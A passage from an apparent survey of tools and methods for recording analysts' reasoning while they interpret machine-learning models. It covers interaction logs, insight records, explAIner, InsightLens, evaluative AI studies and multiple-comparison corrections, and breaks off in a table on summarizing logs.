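The tool saves small adjustments, such as changing a colour or dragging a slider, in an undo list of up to 50 entries. This list is separate from the version tree, where each node represents a different chart design. The tool saves a change only after the analyst has paused for 300 milliseconds, so one drag of the slider counts as one step.

RaivenTracks fetches the data again when it draws a chart instead of storing it in the nodes, so if someone has changed the file, the restored chart may show the new data without warning. An analyst who restored last month's chart of classifier errors could be looking at this month's errors. The tree is also stored in a single browser, so colleagues cannot share it.

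Three visualization researchers tried the tool in sessions of 20 to 30 minutes. They had to recreate four target images in sequence from a CT scan and a data table, and could use the history however they liked. The second image added a histogram to the first. The third replaced the histogram with a slice through the scan, and all three participants went back to the first node and branched from there. For the fourth, two branched from the node that already contained most of what they needed, while the other chose an earlier node and had to rebuild the histogram. All three rated the version history 5 out of 5 for enjoyment, though one expected to lose their place in a larger tree.

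These results show that people can understand and use the tree, but not that it saves time or leads to better conclusions, because Hugie and colleagues designed the tasks to make branching useful and had no comparison group. The trees had only about four nodes, and only one participant used the undo list. Participants were also copying charts rather than interpreting a model. Hugie and colleagues plan a controlled comparison with a version of Raiven that has no history.

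### How much reasoning a log reveals

Wan, Garnett and Ottley (2018), in *Learning and Anticipating Future Actions During Exploratory Data Analysis*, say it is commonly believed that interaction logs contain crucial information about an analyst's reasoning. Their system used people's clicks on a crime map to predict a set of likely next clicks, and the actual next click was in that set 95% to 97% of the time. But a program can predict a click from the colour and position of earlier ones without modelling why the person is clicking.

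Dou, Jeong and colleagues tested the belief more directly in *Recovering Reasoning Process From User Interactions*. They recruited ten financial analysts, with an average of 9.9 years' experience, to look for fraud in bank transfers rather than interpret a model. Each analyst spent 20 minutes searching 300 synthetic transactions with a tool called WireVis, thinking aloud and writing down each transaction they reached a decision about. WireVis logged every event that changed the display. The researchers then used the video and audio to write an account of what each analyst had done and why, and treated this account as the correct answer.

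Four students who knew WireVis but had no training in fraud detection tried to reconstruct these accounts from the logs alone. They used two displays of the logged events and spent an average of 24 minutes on each analyst, including writing annotations. They had to identify strategies, methods and findings. One strategy was to look for suspicious pairs of keywords, such as "Mexico" and "Pharmaceutical". A method was the series of steps an analyst took to carry out a strategy, such as highlighting both words and opening the accounts that contained them. A finding was a decision about a transaction.

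| | Share recovered | With half credit for partly correct answers | Share of students' annotations that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies | 60% | 71% | 55% |
| Methods | 60% | 73% | 58% |
| Findings | 79% | 82% | 76% |

The first column is strict because a student who identified four of a strategy's five keywords received no credit. The last column is lower because it also counts the times students reported something that had not happened.

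The figure for findings is less impressive than it looks, because a student only had to notice that the analyst had made a decision, not say whether the analyst judged the transaction suspicious. The students often did this by looking for gaps in the log, when the analysts had stopped to write. Dou and colleagues reply, fairly, that analysts also pause to make notes in real work, but the log then mainly shows when someone reached a conclusion. The 60% for strategies is better evidence that logs reveal reasoning, since the students had to work out what the analysts were looking for.

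The logs also did not record what the analysts saw. The students did especially badly on the methods of two analysts who had studied spikes in a chart of transactions over time. The students' displays listed the analysts' actions but did not reproduce the chart, so the students could not see the spikes. A log of the cow analyst's work would have the same gap if it recorded that she opened forty heat maps but not that the grass was bright in most of them. Dou and colleagues suggest linking the log to a video of the session. Saved images of the heat maps would serve much the same purpose here.

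Analysts' memories are not a good substitute for a log. In *Helping Users Recall Their Reasoning Process*, by Lipford, Stukes and colleagues, ten analysts (probably the same ten) described their 20 minutes of work immediately afterwards. They remembered most of their strategies, but only one of their 27 descriptions of methods was complete and correct. They also tended to leave out dead ends.

About a year later, Lipford and colleagues ran a second study with ten analysts, two of whom had taken part in the first. This time the analysts also looked at a display of their own logs and described what they had been doing. Without being asked, they gave an average of five reasons each, almost none of which had come up when they relied on memory. About half of these reasons matched what they had said while working. The researchers could not check the rest, and the analysts may have come up with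 some of them afterwards.

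## Recording an insight together with its evidence

A log would not record what the cow analyst concluded from her forty heat maps, so she has to write it down herself. Lipford and colleagues found that people soon forget the steps they took, so she should do it promptly. An insight record stores her conclusion with the evidence for it.

### The fields of a record

Suppose a company uses a text classifier to separate complaints from other customer emails. An analyst notices that some of the "complaints" come from customers thanking the company for a refund, and she suspects that the word "refund" is causing the error. She randomly picks 60 emails that contain the word and that the classifier labelled as complaints. She replaces "refund" with "payment" in each and runs the classifier again. The label changes for 41 of them.

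| Field | Her entry | Question a colleague can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In short emails, the word "refund" is often enough to produce the complaint label | What does she believe, and what result would contradict it? |
| Scope | English emails of up to 200 words, received in March | Does this apply to the German emails I work on? |
| Cases | 60 emails drawn at random from 412, with the original and edited texts | Was the sample fair, and can I repeat the test? |
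| Views | A table of scores before and after each edit, and word highlights for three emails | What did she see? |
| Model version | Version 7 | Is this about the classifier we use now? |
| Explanation method and settings | LIME, 5,000 altered copies of each email, random seed 12 | Should I get the same highlights? |
| Confidence | High for short emails, low for long ones; "payment" may have an effect of its own | Can I act on this, or should I test it first? |
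| Known counterexamples | 10 of the 12 longer emails kept their label, as did 9 of the 48 short ones | Where does the claim fail? |

The label flipped for 39 of the 48 short emails but only 2 of the 12 long ones, so the analyst limited her claim to short emails and kept the long ones in the record. If she had deleted them, a colleague who later tried a long email would think he had refuted her claim.

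The views need some care because a picture of an explanation can look like proof. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026), a framework for analysing what models learn, separates traces from evidence. A trace is anything the analyst observed, and evidence is the justified relation between a trace and a claim. LIME's highlight on "refund" is a trace. It shows that LIME gave the word a high score, while the edited emails show what the classifier does without the word. In this framework, many measurements from one pipeline are not independent evidence, so fifty more LIME highlights would add less than they seem to. It would help if she briefly noted beside each view what she thinks it supports.

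The email analyst should also link to evidence that cannot change. *EPOCH* (2026) describes a system for automated search rather than for human analysts, but its rule applies here. Each reference to evidence must point to a fixed record of one event, including the versions of the input and the evaluator, and never to a vague sentence such as "the previous attempt worked". The analyst should therefore link to the saved scores for her 60 emails, because a live chart may update to show version 8.

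*MindBridge* (2026), a paper on a tool for monitoring people's cognition, recommends showing researchers each model output with its configuration, input source and any missing evidence. In the email example, the analyst never added "refund" to emails that the classifier had not labelled as complaints. That would be a good second test, and she could note it under scope so that her colleague knows where to start.

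### explAIner and its saved cards

Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues (2019) built record-keeping into *explAIner*, a tool for interpreting neural networks. They had reviewed earlier interactive systems and found only three that supported reporting results or tracking changes. *explAIner* extends TensorBoard, a widely used program for inspecting networks built with Google's TensorFlow software.

They divide the work into understanding, diagnosis and refinement, and build all of it from components called explainers. An explainer takes one or more model states, where a state is a trained model with a particular set of weights. It returns either an explanation or a transition function, which is a change that leads from one state to another:

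f: MS₁ → MS₂

MS₁ is the state before the change and MS₂ is the state after it. Analysts use explanations to understand and diagnose a model, and transition functions to refine it. An explainer that takes two states as input can compare them, for instance before and after retraining.

In the understanding view, the analyst sees the network as a graph. She can hover over a part for a short description or click it for a longer article. In the diagnosis view, she picks an explanation method from a toolbox ordered from methods that treat the model as a whole to methods that examine single parts. If she chooses LIME, she selects an input, and the system runs the trained model on it and shows the prediction and explanation on a card. A second card explains how LIME works and how to read its output. The refinement view recommends changes to the network, using rules of thumb about its structure,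 the apparent task and the earlier findings.

A provenance bar stays on screen throughout. The analyst can save any card to it and add a note. In the fourth view, reporting, she can rearrange the saved cards, edit her notes and export them together as an account of what she did.

Spinner and colleagues illustrate the bar with an image of a seven that a network misclassified. The first card holds a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to the prediction. The second holds the result of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the output score among the pixels by passing it back through the network. The third holds explAIner's recommendation to use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The analyst runs both methods again after the change, and the fourth and fifth cards show that the new network, which now classifies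 the seven correctly, focuses on the relevant parts of the digit.

A colleague can quickly follow this sequence and see what was wrong, what the analyst changed and what happened next. But by Spinner and colleagues' definition, changing a network's architecture produces a different model, not just a new state. The first two cards and the last two therefore concern different models, and each card needs a model version. The five cards also cover only one image, so the colleague can't tell whether the new network reads other sevens correctly or fails on digits that the old one got right. The analyst would have to add the insight's scope and look for counterexamples herself.

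Spinner and colleagues note that they could have automated the tracking, but they left it to the user so that she could pick out the important findings. This keeps the bar short, but it contains only what she thought was important at the time. If she looked at six explanations and saved only the one that fitted her idea, her colleague would not see the other five. A card also preserved a result without a way back to the analysis that produced it, though they mention restoring saved states as a possible extension.

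Nine people used explAIner in individual sessions of about an hour to interpret two networks that read handwritten digits, one simple and one complex. Two participants were novices, two used models but had no experience of deep learning, and five were developers familiar with TensorFlow. Each participant controlled the system and thought aloud while a member of the research team sat with them. The researcher also interviewed them before and after.

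All nine participants liked the provenance and reporting features and would use them to communicate their results. The developers wanted to exchange findings with colleagues, while the novices and model users mainly wanted to justify their decisions. Participants asked for better annotation tools, more export formats and other layouts. Their opinions of the rest of the system were more mixed. Many criticised the graph of the network, half thought the system too complex for beginners, and some doubted that it could recommend refinements well.

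Several participants also did not trust the explanations. Spinner and colleagues noticed this more among developers and novices than among model users, and they propose explaining the explanation methods in more depth. A saved card looks equally reliable whether or not its explanation is good, so a confidence field would let participants record their doubts on the card. The sessions did not test whether the cards helped anyone reach or check a conclusion, and the nine participants were likely to be polite about the tool because they worked beside a member of the team that built it.

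### Linking a note to the data

Later tools tie notes more closely to the data, though the two described here are not for interpreting models. *EVis+* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for geoscientists who study sensor data, such as recordings of when rocks crack. A language model extracts findings from published papers. The researcher picks a finding, and the system turns it into a hypothesis with charts to test it. When she notices something, she saves a note card tied to that hypothesis. The card holds the data she selected, the charts, her comments and summary statistics. Clicking the card restores the selection, which explAIner's cards could not do. She can also export the notes with the hypothesis and the published finding behind it.

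In the email example, the selected data would be the 60 emails, and the summary statistics would include the share that changed label. A colleague could click the card to read the emails and might notice that most of the ones that kept their label mention a lawyer.

Yang and colleagues checked the links between the extracted findings and the papers, though they did not test the note cards. Their results apply to any record that cites evidence. An automatic check traced 92.7% of 1,338 quoted passages to the papers, and 95.4% of the traced passages had the right paper attached. But one reviewer found a claim that went further than its evidence, even though the quotation was real. It stated that carbon dioxide above ten percent slows the growth of algae, when the cited paper had tested only ten percent. A separate scope field makes this mistake easier to catch, because the reader can compare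 what the analyst tested with what she claims.

Confidence labels also caused problems. EVis+ labeled one explanation for rock cracking well established because many papers supported it. A geoscientist opened the excerpts and found that much of the support was observational, with little direct testing. All seven researchers who reviewed sets of extracted findings asked for clearer signals of how strong the evidence was. A label such as "high" is not much use without a reason, so the email analyst's note about the word "payment" is probably the most valuable part of her confidence entry.

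A second approach describes an insight by the things it mentions. He, Vuong and Jacucci (2022), in *Characterizing Visualization Insights through Entity-Based Interaction*, asked online participants to explore carbon dioxide emissions from 43 countries and write at least five notes each. Participants could cite a map, a line chart, a country, a year or someone else's note by clicking on it while writing. The tool placed a small bar beside each country and year to show how many notes cited it, and clicking the bar opened those notes. In a tool for classifiers, the bars could sit beside individual emails, words or data slices, so someone about to investigate the word "refund" would see that a colleague had already written about it.

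The study collected 828 notes from 158 people. Two researchers developed criteria for classifying the notes, and a program predicted the classes, first from what each person had clicked on before saving the note and then from what the note cited. One task was to tell whether a note described a single country, compared several or treated them as a group. One type of prediction model was right 52% of the time using the clicks and 76% using the citations. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.22 to 0.60. For telling overviews from details, agreement rose from 0.12 to 0.27, which is still weak.

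The comparison somewhat favours citations. The number of countries a note cites is nearly enough to tell whether it is about one country or several, while the clicks included everything since the start of the session, much of it unrelated to the note. Even so, the result makes sense, because people click on many things before they know what they think, and cite things afterwards. For an insight record, a handful of cited emails is likely to be a better guide to the claim than the two hundred clicks that came before it.

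### Notes by hand, notes by machine

Most tools still rely on people to write the notes. *A Survey on Annotations in Information Visualization* (2024) lists thirteen works on provenance with manual annotation, six with semi-automatic annotation and two with automatic annotation, counting some works more than once.

Writing notes takes time. Participants in He and colleagues' study took a median of 14 minutes 45 seconds, while people in two earlier studies of similar emissions charts did about as much exploring in around two minutes. He and colleagues attribute the difference to the notes. Participants wrote about five notes each, so the difference comes to nearly two and a half minutes a note. This estimate is crude, because the studies had different tasks and settings, and some of the time must have gone on reading other people's notes. At that rate, an analyst who saved ten insights in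 an afternoon would spend about 25 minutes on them.

Writing notes also interrupts analysis. In He and colleagues' tool, clicking a country on the map cited it instead of selecting it, and three participants found the citing confusing. Taking notes is even harder in a meeting, where people talk and point at charts too quickly for anyone to record them well. *A Deixis-Centered Approach for Documenting Remote Synchronous Communication around Data Visualizations* (2024) describes a way to generate notes automatically from what participants say and point to. It also cites work by Kim and colleagues suggesting that writing directly on a chart interrupts people less than writing in a separate document.

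Automatic logs avoid these problems but leave out analysts' reasons. *Narrative Scaffolding* (2025) makes the same criticism of provenance systems in general. The logs are also long, and *From Data Dump to Digestible Chunks* (2024) treats making them readable as a major unsolved problem.

Language models allow a third option, in which software also writes the insights. For *InsightLens*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2024) began by watching eight data analysts explore a table of films by chatting with a language model. The analysts had to summarise long replies, scroll back for the right chart and copy code into a document in case they needed to reproduce a result. When they rephrased a question several times, the evidence for one insight was scattered over several replies.

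In InsightLens, a second language model reads each exchange, writes a one-sentence insight and attaches the code, output, charts and explanation that support it. If the analyst asks a follow-up question, the model can revise the earlier insight instead of adding another. InsightLens also scores how interesting each insight is from 1 to 5, by adding 0.6 times a rating of the topic's importance to 0.4 times a rating of the statistical pattern and rounding the result. The analyst can change the score. The score doesn't measure confidence, so a striking result from a faulty query could easily score 5.

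Weng and colleagues tested the system's recording of insights on 100 questions about ten datasets. The system captured 176 of the 193 insights they had identified by hand, or 91%. The evidence was entirely correct in 92 of 104 records, or 88%. Of the twelve faulty records, five lacked the code or its output, and seven contained explanations that did not match the insight, some of which were invented. When the system missed something, it had often kept only the most prominent results. For example, when asked about discounts by phone brand, it recorded only the highest and lowest. This is a concern for analysts of classifiers, because a counterexample is often a single unremarkable case in the middle of a list.

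Twelve data analysts compared InsightLens with an ordinary chat window and a document editor. They were exploring data about housing and colleges, not interpreting a model. In 15-minute sessions, they recorded an average of 10.4 insights with InsightLens and 7.4 without it on the first dataset, and 11.1 and 7.3 on the second. With InsightLens, they also looked at about three more columns each time, perhaps because a display showed which columns they had neglected. They rated the reduction in effort at 4.75 out of 5.

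These savings are real, but the study counted insights without judging whether they were right. About one record in nine was faulty in the earlier test, and an analyst who records faster may also check less. Weng and colleagues warn that full automation could lead people to rely too much on the system and overlook insights that need human interpretation. However, participants often used the attached evidence to check whether the language model had handled the data properly, which would have been tedious in the plain chat.

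It makes sense to divide the recording between the analyst and the software according to what each knows. Gotz and Zhou (2009), in *Characterizing users' visual analytic activity for insight provenance*, argued for combining notes with automatic capture because each has fundamental limitations alone. They proposed recording actions, or steps large enough to be meaningful to the user, rather than single clicks and key presses. They catalogued common actions by observing several systems and, according to *Insight Provenance Modeling*, built them into a prototype called HARVEST.

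In the email example, the classifier tool already has the data for four of the eight fields: the cases, the views, the model version and the explanation settings. When the analyst presses save, the tool can fill these in and leave her to write the claim and her confidence in it, which might take a minute. Scope and counterexamples can wait until she shares the record, when the tool could list the emails in her sample that did not fit the claim and give her the option to narrow it. A language model could draft the claim, but it should leave the confidence field blank. The tool keeps its full log in the background, so a colleague can check how many sets of highlights she looked at.

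## Testing hypotheses and counting what was tried

If an analyst has saved ten insights, several may rest on the same evidence and two may conflict. To reach a conclusion, she has to state a hypothesis, look for evidence that could count against it, and compare it with other explanations. She also has to keep count of what she tried, because anyone who looks at enough charts will find a striking one by chance.

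Suppose the cow analyst hypothesizes that grass behind an animal raises its cow score. A useful interface would let her write down what result would contradict this hypothesis, link her insight records to it as evidence for or against, and list rival hypotheses beside it. One rival is that photographers stood closer to the cows on grass, so those cows fill more of the picture. Another is that the classifier responds to anything green.

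| What she observed | Grass | Size of the cow | Green colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps are bright on the grass | For | Weakly against | For |
| Most cows lose the label when she pastes them onto a beach at the same size | For | Against | For |
| Most cows also lose it in front of a green wall, again at the same size | For | Against | Against |

All three observations support the grass hypothesis, but the first two support green colour just as well, and only the third, with the wall, distinguishes between the two hypotheses. In a plain list of evidence for grass, the three would look equally useful. The table also makes it easier to notice a missing column, such as the hypothesis that pasting itself disturbs the classifier, whatever the new background is. She could check this by pasting some cows onto other fields.

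When an analyst drops a hypothesis, she should record why. If she writes "Refuted, because cows of the same size lost the label in version 3", her colleague has a reason to leave the size hypothesis alone, at least until the team retrains the classifier. If she writes "No time to test", he knows to test it himself.

### Narrative Scaffolding

*Narrative Scaffolding* describes a system that builds much of this structure from ordinary writing. The researchers designed it for data analysis in general, and nobody in their studies was interpreting a model. They first surveyed 48 people who often explore data. Of these, 44 said their reasoning often went undocumented, 29 restarted or duplicated their workspace when their thinking changed, and 25 said they had abandoned questions without resolving them.

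An analyst writes a sentence such as "Asia is cheaper but more crowded" and presses a button to see evidence. The system finds the prepared statements about the dataset that most closely match her sentence, runs the database queries paired with them, and draws their charts. The sentence and its charts stay linked, so she can select either one to find the other. She can also start from a chart by pressing "Capture". A language model then uses her five most recent interactions and her current text to draft a sentence that she can accept. A timeline stores each change to the text and how it altered her reasoning, for example by shifting the focus from regions to cities.

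A board collects the analyst's questions. A language model reads her text, turns hypotheses and intentions into questions, and marks each one as open, resolved or stalled. The model can also add a likely answer and justification drawn from her text, and link questions when one prompted, narrowed or replaced another. If the analyst in the cow example had wondered about the cows' size and never returned to it, the board would show that question as stalled. The board has no field for why a question stalled, so she would have to explain that in her text.

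The paper's introduction describes the system as detecting opportunities to branch, but users start the branches themselves. An analyst selects a sentence and creates a second path, which inherits everything written before that point. The language model can prompt her to reflect by pointing to an earlier sentence that conflicts with the current one. The researchers acknowledge that someone committed to her first story may not notice that she needs an alternative, and they leave automatic warnings about this to future systems.

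The main study had 20 participants, who all used the charting programs Power BI or Tableau at least once a week. Each completed two tasks, recommending city boroughs to live in and recommending travel destinations. They used the system for one task and a conventional charting tool for the other. Both tools used the same data and turned text into queries the same way.

| Average per participant | With the system | With the conventional tool |
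|---|---|---|
| Time | 31.6 minutes | 29.8 minutes |
| Insights | 15.65 | 6.85 |
| Alternatives considered | 8.75 | 3.25 |
| Factors examined, out of 8 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Factors used in the recommendation | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Moments of reflection | 14.8 | 6.5 |
| Confidence in defending the reasoning, out of 7 | 5.9 | 3.15 |

These differences are large, and participants also found the system less mentally demanding. Reflection on open questions rose thirteenfold, though the conventional tool had no board to prompt it. Participants were not significantly more confident about presenting their conclusions.

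The tasks had no correct answers, so nobody could check whether the extra insights were true. The researchers therefore do not claim that the system reduces bias or improves accuracy. They also suggest that people who write a claim first may read the charts as confirming it. A chart beside a claim may not test it. Six visualization experts rated the system's output for 100 vague prompts, and in 77% of the ratings the expert agreed that the charts fitted the intent. But for a prompt about "unexpectedly safe" neighbourhoods, the system produced averages and correlations, when the analyst would have needed to see the outliers.

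### Frames, and evidence for each option

The data-frame theory of sensemaking helps explain why people find it hard to give up their first interpretation. Gary Klein and colleagues developed it by observing people make decisions in real settings. A frame is an explanation that organises observations, such as "this mole is a melanoma". Data are the signals a person picks out, such as the mole's irregular shape. People fit data into a frame and adjust the frame to fit the data, until the two agree. The frame therefore influences which data they look for.

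Zheng, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making*, turn the theory into a procedure, with frames as hypotheses and data as evidence. At step t, a person extracts evidence Eₜ from the raw information and uses it to retrieve a set of candidate hypotheses Hₜ. Each hypothesis H gets a score s(Eₜ, H) between 0 and 1 for how well it explains the evidence. The person accepts the best one if

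s(Eₜ, H) ≥ δ

where δ is the acceptance threshold. If no hypothesis reaches δ, the person gathers more evidence, considers more hypotheses, or does both.

Suppose the cow analyst sets δ at 0.8. After the heat maps and the beach test, she gives grass and green colour 0.6 each, so she goes on to the wall test. Grass then rises to 0.85 and colour falls to 0.2, so she can stop. The procedure would also have let her stop if colour had scored 0.84, though she would then have had little reason to choose grass over colour. An interface based on this procedure should therefore show the gap between the two highest-scoring hypotheses.

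Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which draws on the data-frame theory. An evaluative tool helps people narrow down the options, then provides evidence for and against the ones they choose to examine. Most decision aids recommend one answer and explain it, but an evaluative tool need not recommend any.

Zheng and colleagues built a prototype for diagnosing skin cancer. It lists the features that a model found in a photograph and the diagnoses that fit them, with supporting and contradicting features under each diagnosis. If the doctor corrects a feature, the list changes, and melanoma may appear as a new possibility. Features she has confirmed are a different colour from those she has not checked. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested the prototype with dermatologists. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a similar tool,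 which other researchers can download as a Python package.

For someone interpreting a model, the options would be rival claims about it, like the columns in the cow table. Participants in the three experiments below made decisions about houses, incomes and word puzzles with help from a model, so none of the experiments tested this use.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 members of the public to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices. The researchers measured how strongly a feature x supports a hypothesis h by its weight of evidence:

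woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

If 60% of high-priced houses have air conditioning and 30% of other houses do, air conditioning has a weight of log 2, or about 0.69, in favour of a high price. A negative weight counts against the hypothesis.

The third group made the best decisions, with an average Brier score of 0.267, compared with 0.290 for the group that saw predictions. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. The third group agreed with the model's wrong predictions 53% of the time, compared with 74% in the first group, but it also rejected correct predictions more often (24% compared with 18%). The groups took about the same time.

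Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which gave people an advantage if they disagreed with it. If the model were wrong only 10% of the time, the same rates would mean that people followed about two fewer wrong predictions in every hundred but rejected about six more correct ones. The evidence could also be misleading. For one expensive house, it favoured a medium price, and all the participants who saw the evidence for every option chose medium.

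Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He randomly assigned 375 people in Germany to five groups and asked them to estimate how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. The evaluative group could press buttons to see the evidence for and against. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without help and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. The evaluative group therefore scored worst of the three, though the differences were not statistically significant. Its participants also took about ten seconds longer per decision than those in the other two groups, and only 63% of them opened all the evidence in every round.

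Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at how much evidence people require before they say yes. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. The researchers calculated each person's threshold as

c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of real themes the person accepted, F is the share of false themes the person accepted, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A person who says yes more readily has a lower c. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the three groups that saw recommendations had thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than people without help. The group that explored evidence without a recommendation was only 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference. It was also the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle against 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

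A lower threshold is not always worse, since people without help were so cautious in this task that they would have missed many real themes. But for an analyst about to report a fault in a model, it matters if the interface makes her accept weaker evidence without her noticing.

Miller is an author of both favourable studies, and the independent one found no gain. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also objects that evaluative AI takes more mental effort, and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. An analyst of a model also has the difficulty that nobody gives her a list of options. The house buyers' three prices included the right answer, but the true explanation of the cow scores may be one she has not thought of.

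### How many looks

Considering more hypotheses has a statistical cost. Suppose a test has a probability α of raising a false alarm when there is nothing to find. The chance that it raises none is 1 − α, so if an analyst runs m independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)^m

When there is nothing to find, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual α of 0.05 is 5% for one test, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Participants in the *Narrative Scaffolding* study recorded about seven insights with the conventional tool and sixteen with the new one. If each insight had been a test at the 5% level and there had been nothing to find, the chance of at least one false alarm would have risen from 30% to 56%.

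Suppose the animal classifier gets 10% of its test photographs wrong. An analyst looks at the 80 photographs taken in fog and finds 16 errors, or 20%. If fog made no difference, she would expect 8. The probability of 16 or more errors by chance is

p = Σ C(80, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁸⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 16 to 80

which is about 0.005. This is well below 0.05, so she seems to have found a real weakness.

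But her history shows that fog was the last of 20 slices she examined, after night, snow, close-ups and others. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. Her result fails at this threshold, but the same 16 errors would have passed if she had examined nine slices or fewer. A colleague who sees only the saved insight about fog cannot tell which threshold applies, even if the analyst filled in its fields carefully.

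The failed test does not show that fog is harmless. With one more error, 17 out of 80, the result would have passed even the stricter threshold. The correction also makes real faults harder to find. If the true error rate in fog is 20%, a sample of 80 has about a 75% chance of passing the 0.05 threshold but only a 43% chance of passing the 0.0025 threshold. She should keep fog on her list as a suspected problem and test it again.

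In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how often people exploring data report patterns that are not real. They generated synthetic datasets, so they knew which patterns were true. According to *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021), 28 moderately experienced analysts used an interactive tool to look for reliable observations. Over 60% of the insights they reported were false.

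This figure is close to the 64% above, but it measures the share of reported insights that were wrong. It probably depends on how many real patterns the data contain, since an analyst has more chances to be wrong than right when there are few. The participants were exploring tables of data, and someone interpreting a model might do better or worse. Still, most of what the participants reported was noise, even though they were looking for reliable findings.

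Zgraggen and colleagues also compared two ways to confirm an insight. One used a separate validation dataset, and the other used the original data but corrected for every visual comparison a person had made, including those that led to no insight. The two methods achieved similar results, so a sufficiently complete history of comparisons can partly substitute for new data. However, Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023) point out in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* that this correction required a manual review of each person's interactions and eye movements.

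A tool needs a simpler rule, and *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) proposes counting every chart as a hypothesis unless the user says otherwise. This could count too many, because it would include a chart that the fog analyst opened only to check that her photographs had loaded. It could also count too few, because one bar chart of error rates by weather lets her compare a dozen slices. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* questions the comparison between using charts and testing significance, since people also use charts to diagnose faults in data and to describe it. The fairest solution may be to let the analyst mark charts as checks or descriptions, and to keep those marks in the history, where a colleague can dispute them. An accurate count matters even more when she tests thousands of activations or when an agent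 generates the hypotheses for her.

Even with a perfect count, standard corrections have a problem. *VizRec* (2018) notes that they assume someone fixed the list of tests without looking at the data, while in exploration each result suggests the next test. If snow had looked bad, the analyst might have spent the afternoon on snow and never opened the fog slice. *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization* (2018) calls such choices forking paths and suggests another remedy, regularization, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. She could add 80 imaginary photographs with the usual 10% error rate to her fog slice, which would lower its estimated rate from 20% to 15%. The number of imaginary photographs is a judgement, and she should record it.

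### Fresh data and plans made in advance

*VizRec* describes testing on an independent sample as the simplest and safest method. The analyst explores one set of photographs freely, chooses her best hypothesis, and tests it on photographs she did not use to choose it. She then has to correct only for the hypotheses she tests on the new set. If she tests only the fog hypothesis, the threshold is 0.05 again, however many slices she explored before.

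Suppose she collects 80 new photographs taken in fog and needs at least 14 errors to pass the test. If the true error rate is 20%, she has about a 75% chance of passing. But she chose fog because its first result looked bad, so that result probably overstated the problem. If the true rate is 15%, her chance falls to 31%. To raise it to 90%, she would need between 350 and 400 photographs taken in real fog, and someone would have to find them all and label the animals.

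She could save money by setting aside part of the original test set before she starts, but that would leave her fewer photographs to explore, and rare slices may become too small to study. She could also add artificial fog to clear, labeled photographs. This is cheap and tests the effect of fog more directly than comparing different photographs does, but the classifier may react differently to artificial fog than to real fog.

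Fresh data also becomes less useful for confirmation each time it is reused. If the fog hypothesis fails and the analyst tests mist on the same new photographs, she has started using them for exploration. An interface can help by keeping the confirmation set closed until she submits a hypothesis, then recording every time she opens it. The same record should include colleagues' tests on that set.

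Advance registration adds a plan that the analyst writes before she sees the new results. She records the hypothesis, the model version, the number of photographs and the result that would count as support, here 14 errors out of 80. She also defines fog, perhaps as visibility below 200 metres. Otherwise she could adjust the definition afterwards until it covered enough errors. If a tool timestamps the plan and links it to the log, her colleague can check that she wrote it before running the test.

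Koonchanok and colleagues report that registration is associated with more published null results, which suggests it reduces the bias towards positive findings. They warn that formal registration is difficult and may be too restrictive for visual analysis. They tested a lighter version in which people stated their expectations before seeing the data. Online participants used scatterplots, some of which showed misleading samples, to judge relationships such as the one between programmers' income and free time. Those who first drew the trend they expected made 21% more correct inferences and 12% fewer false discoveries than those who did not.

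This gives some support for having analysts record what they expect before a tool shows them an explanation, although these participants were judging ordinary data. In a second experiment, highlighting counterevidence and the uncertainty of the sample had no significant further benefit. By contrast, *Odds and insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) found that displaying uncertainty could lead to fewer false discoveries than making no correction, in a task with many comparisons where participants were paid according to their decisions. Showing uncertainty may therefore help, but designers should not assume that a warning beside a chart will change what people conclude from it.

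Drawing an expected trend takes much less work than writing a full plan, so an analyst could do it for most charts and save registration for claims that someone will spend time or money acting on. She should still be able to change a registered plan when something goes wrong, for example to exclude duplicates if they turn out to make up a third of the new fog photographs. The tool should keep the original plan beside the new one and record why she changed it and whether she had already seen the results.

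## Showing the history back to analysts and colleagues

A complete log contains every slice the fog analyst looked at, but her colleague has to find them among hundreds of entries for sorting, scrolling and reopening photographs. Each entry means little by itself. Opening photograph 2,231 might have been part of a careful test or a mistaken click, and he can only tell which from the entries around it. *From Data Dump to Digestible Chunks* warns that so much detail gives the reader a second sensemaking task, analysing someone else's analysis before he can use it.

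### From a log to a summary

Suppose the cow analyst's first afternoon produced a log of 400 entries. A tool can shorten a log like this by dividing the session into segments, labeling each segment, selecting what to show, and linking the result to the saved states behind it.

| Time | Entries | Label | What the summary shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00–1:25 | 90 | Browsing mistakes | Sorted by score, opened 60 photographs, mostly cows |
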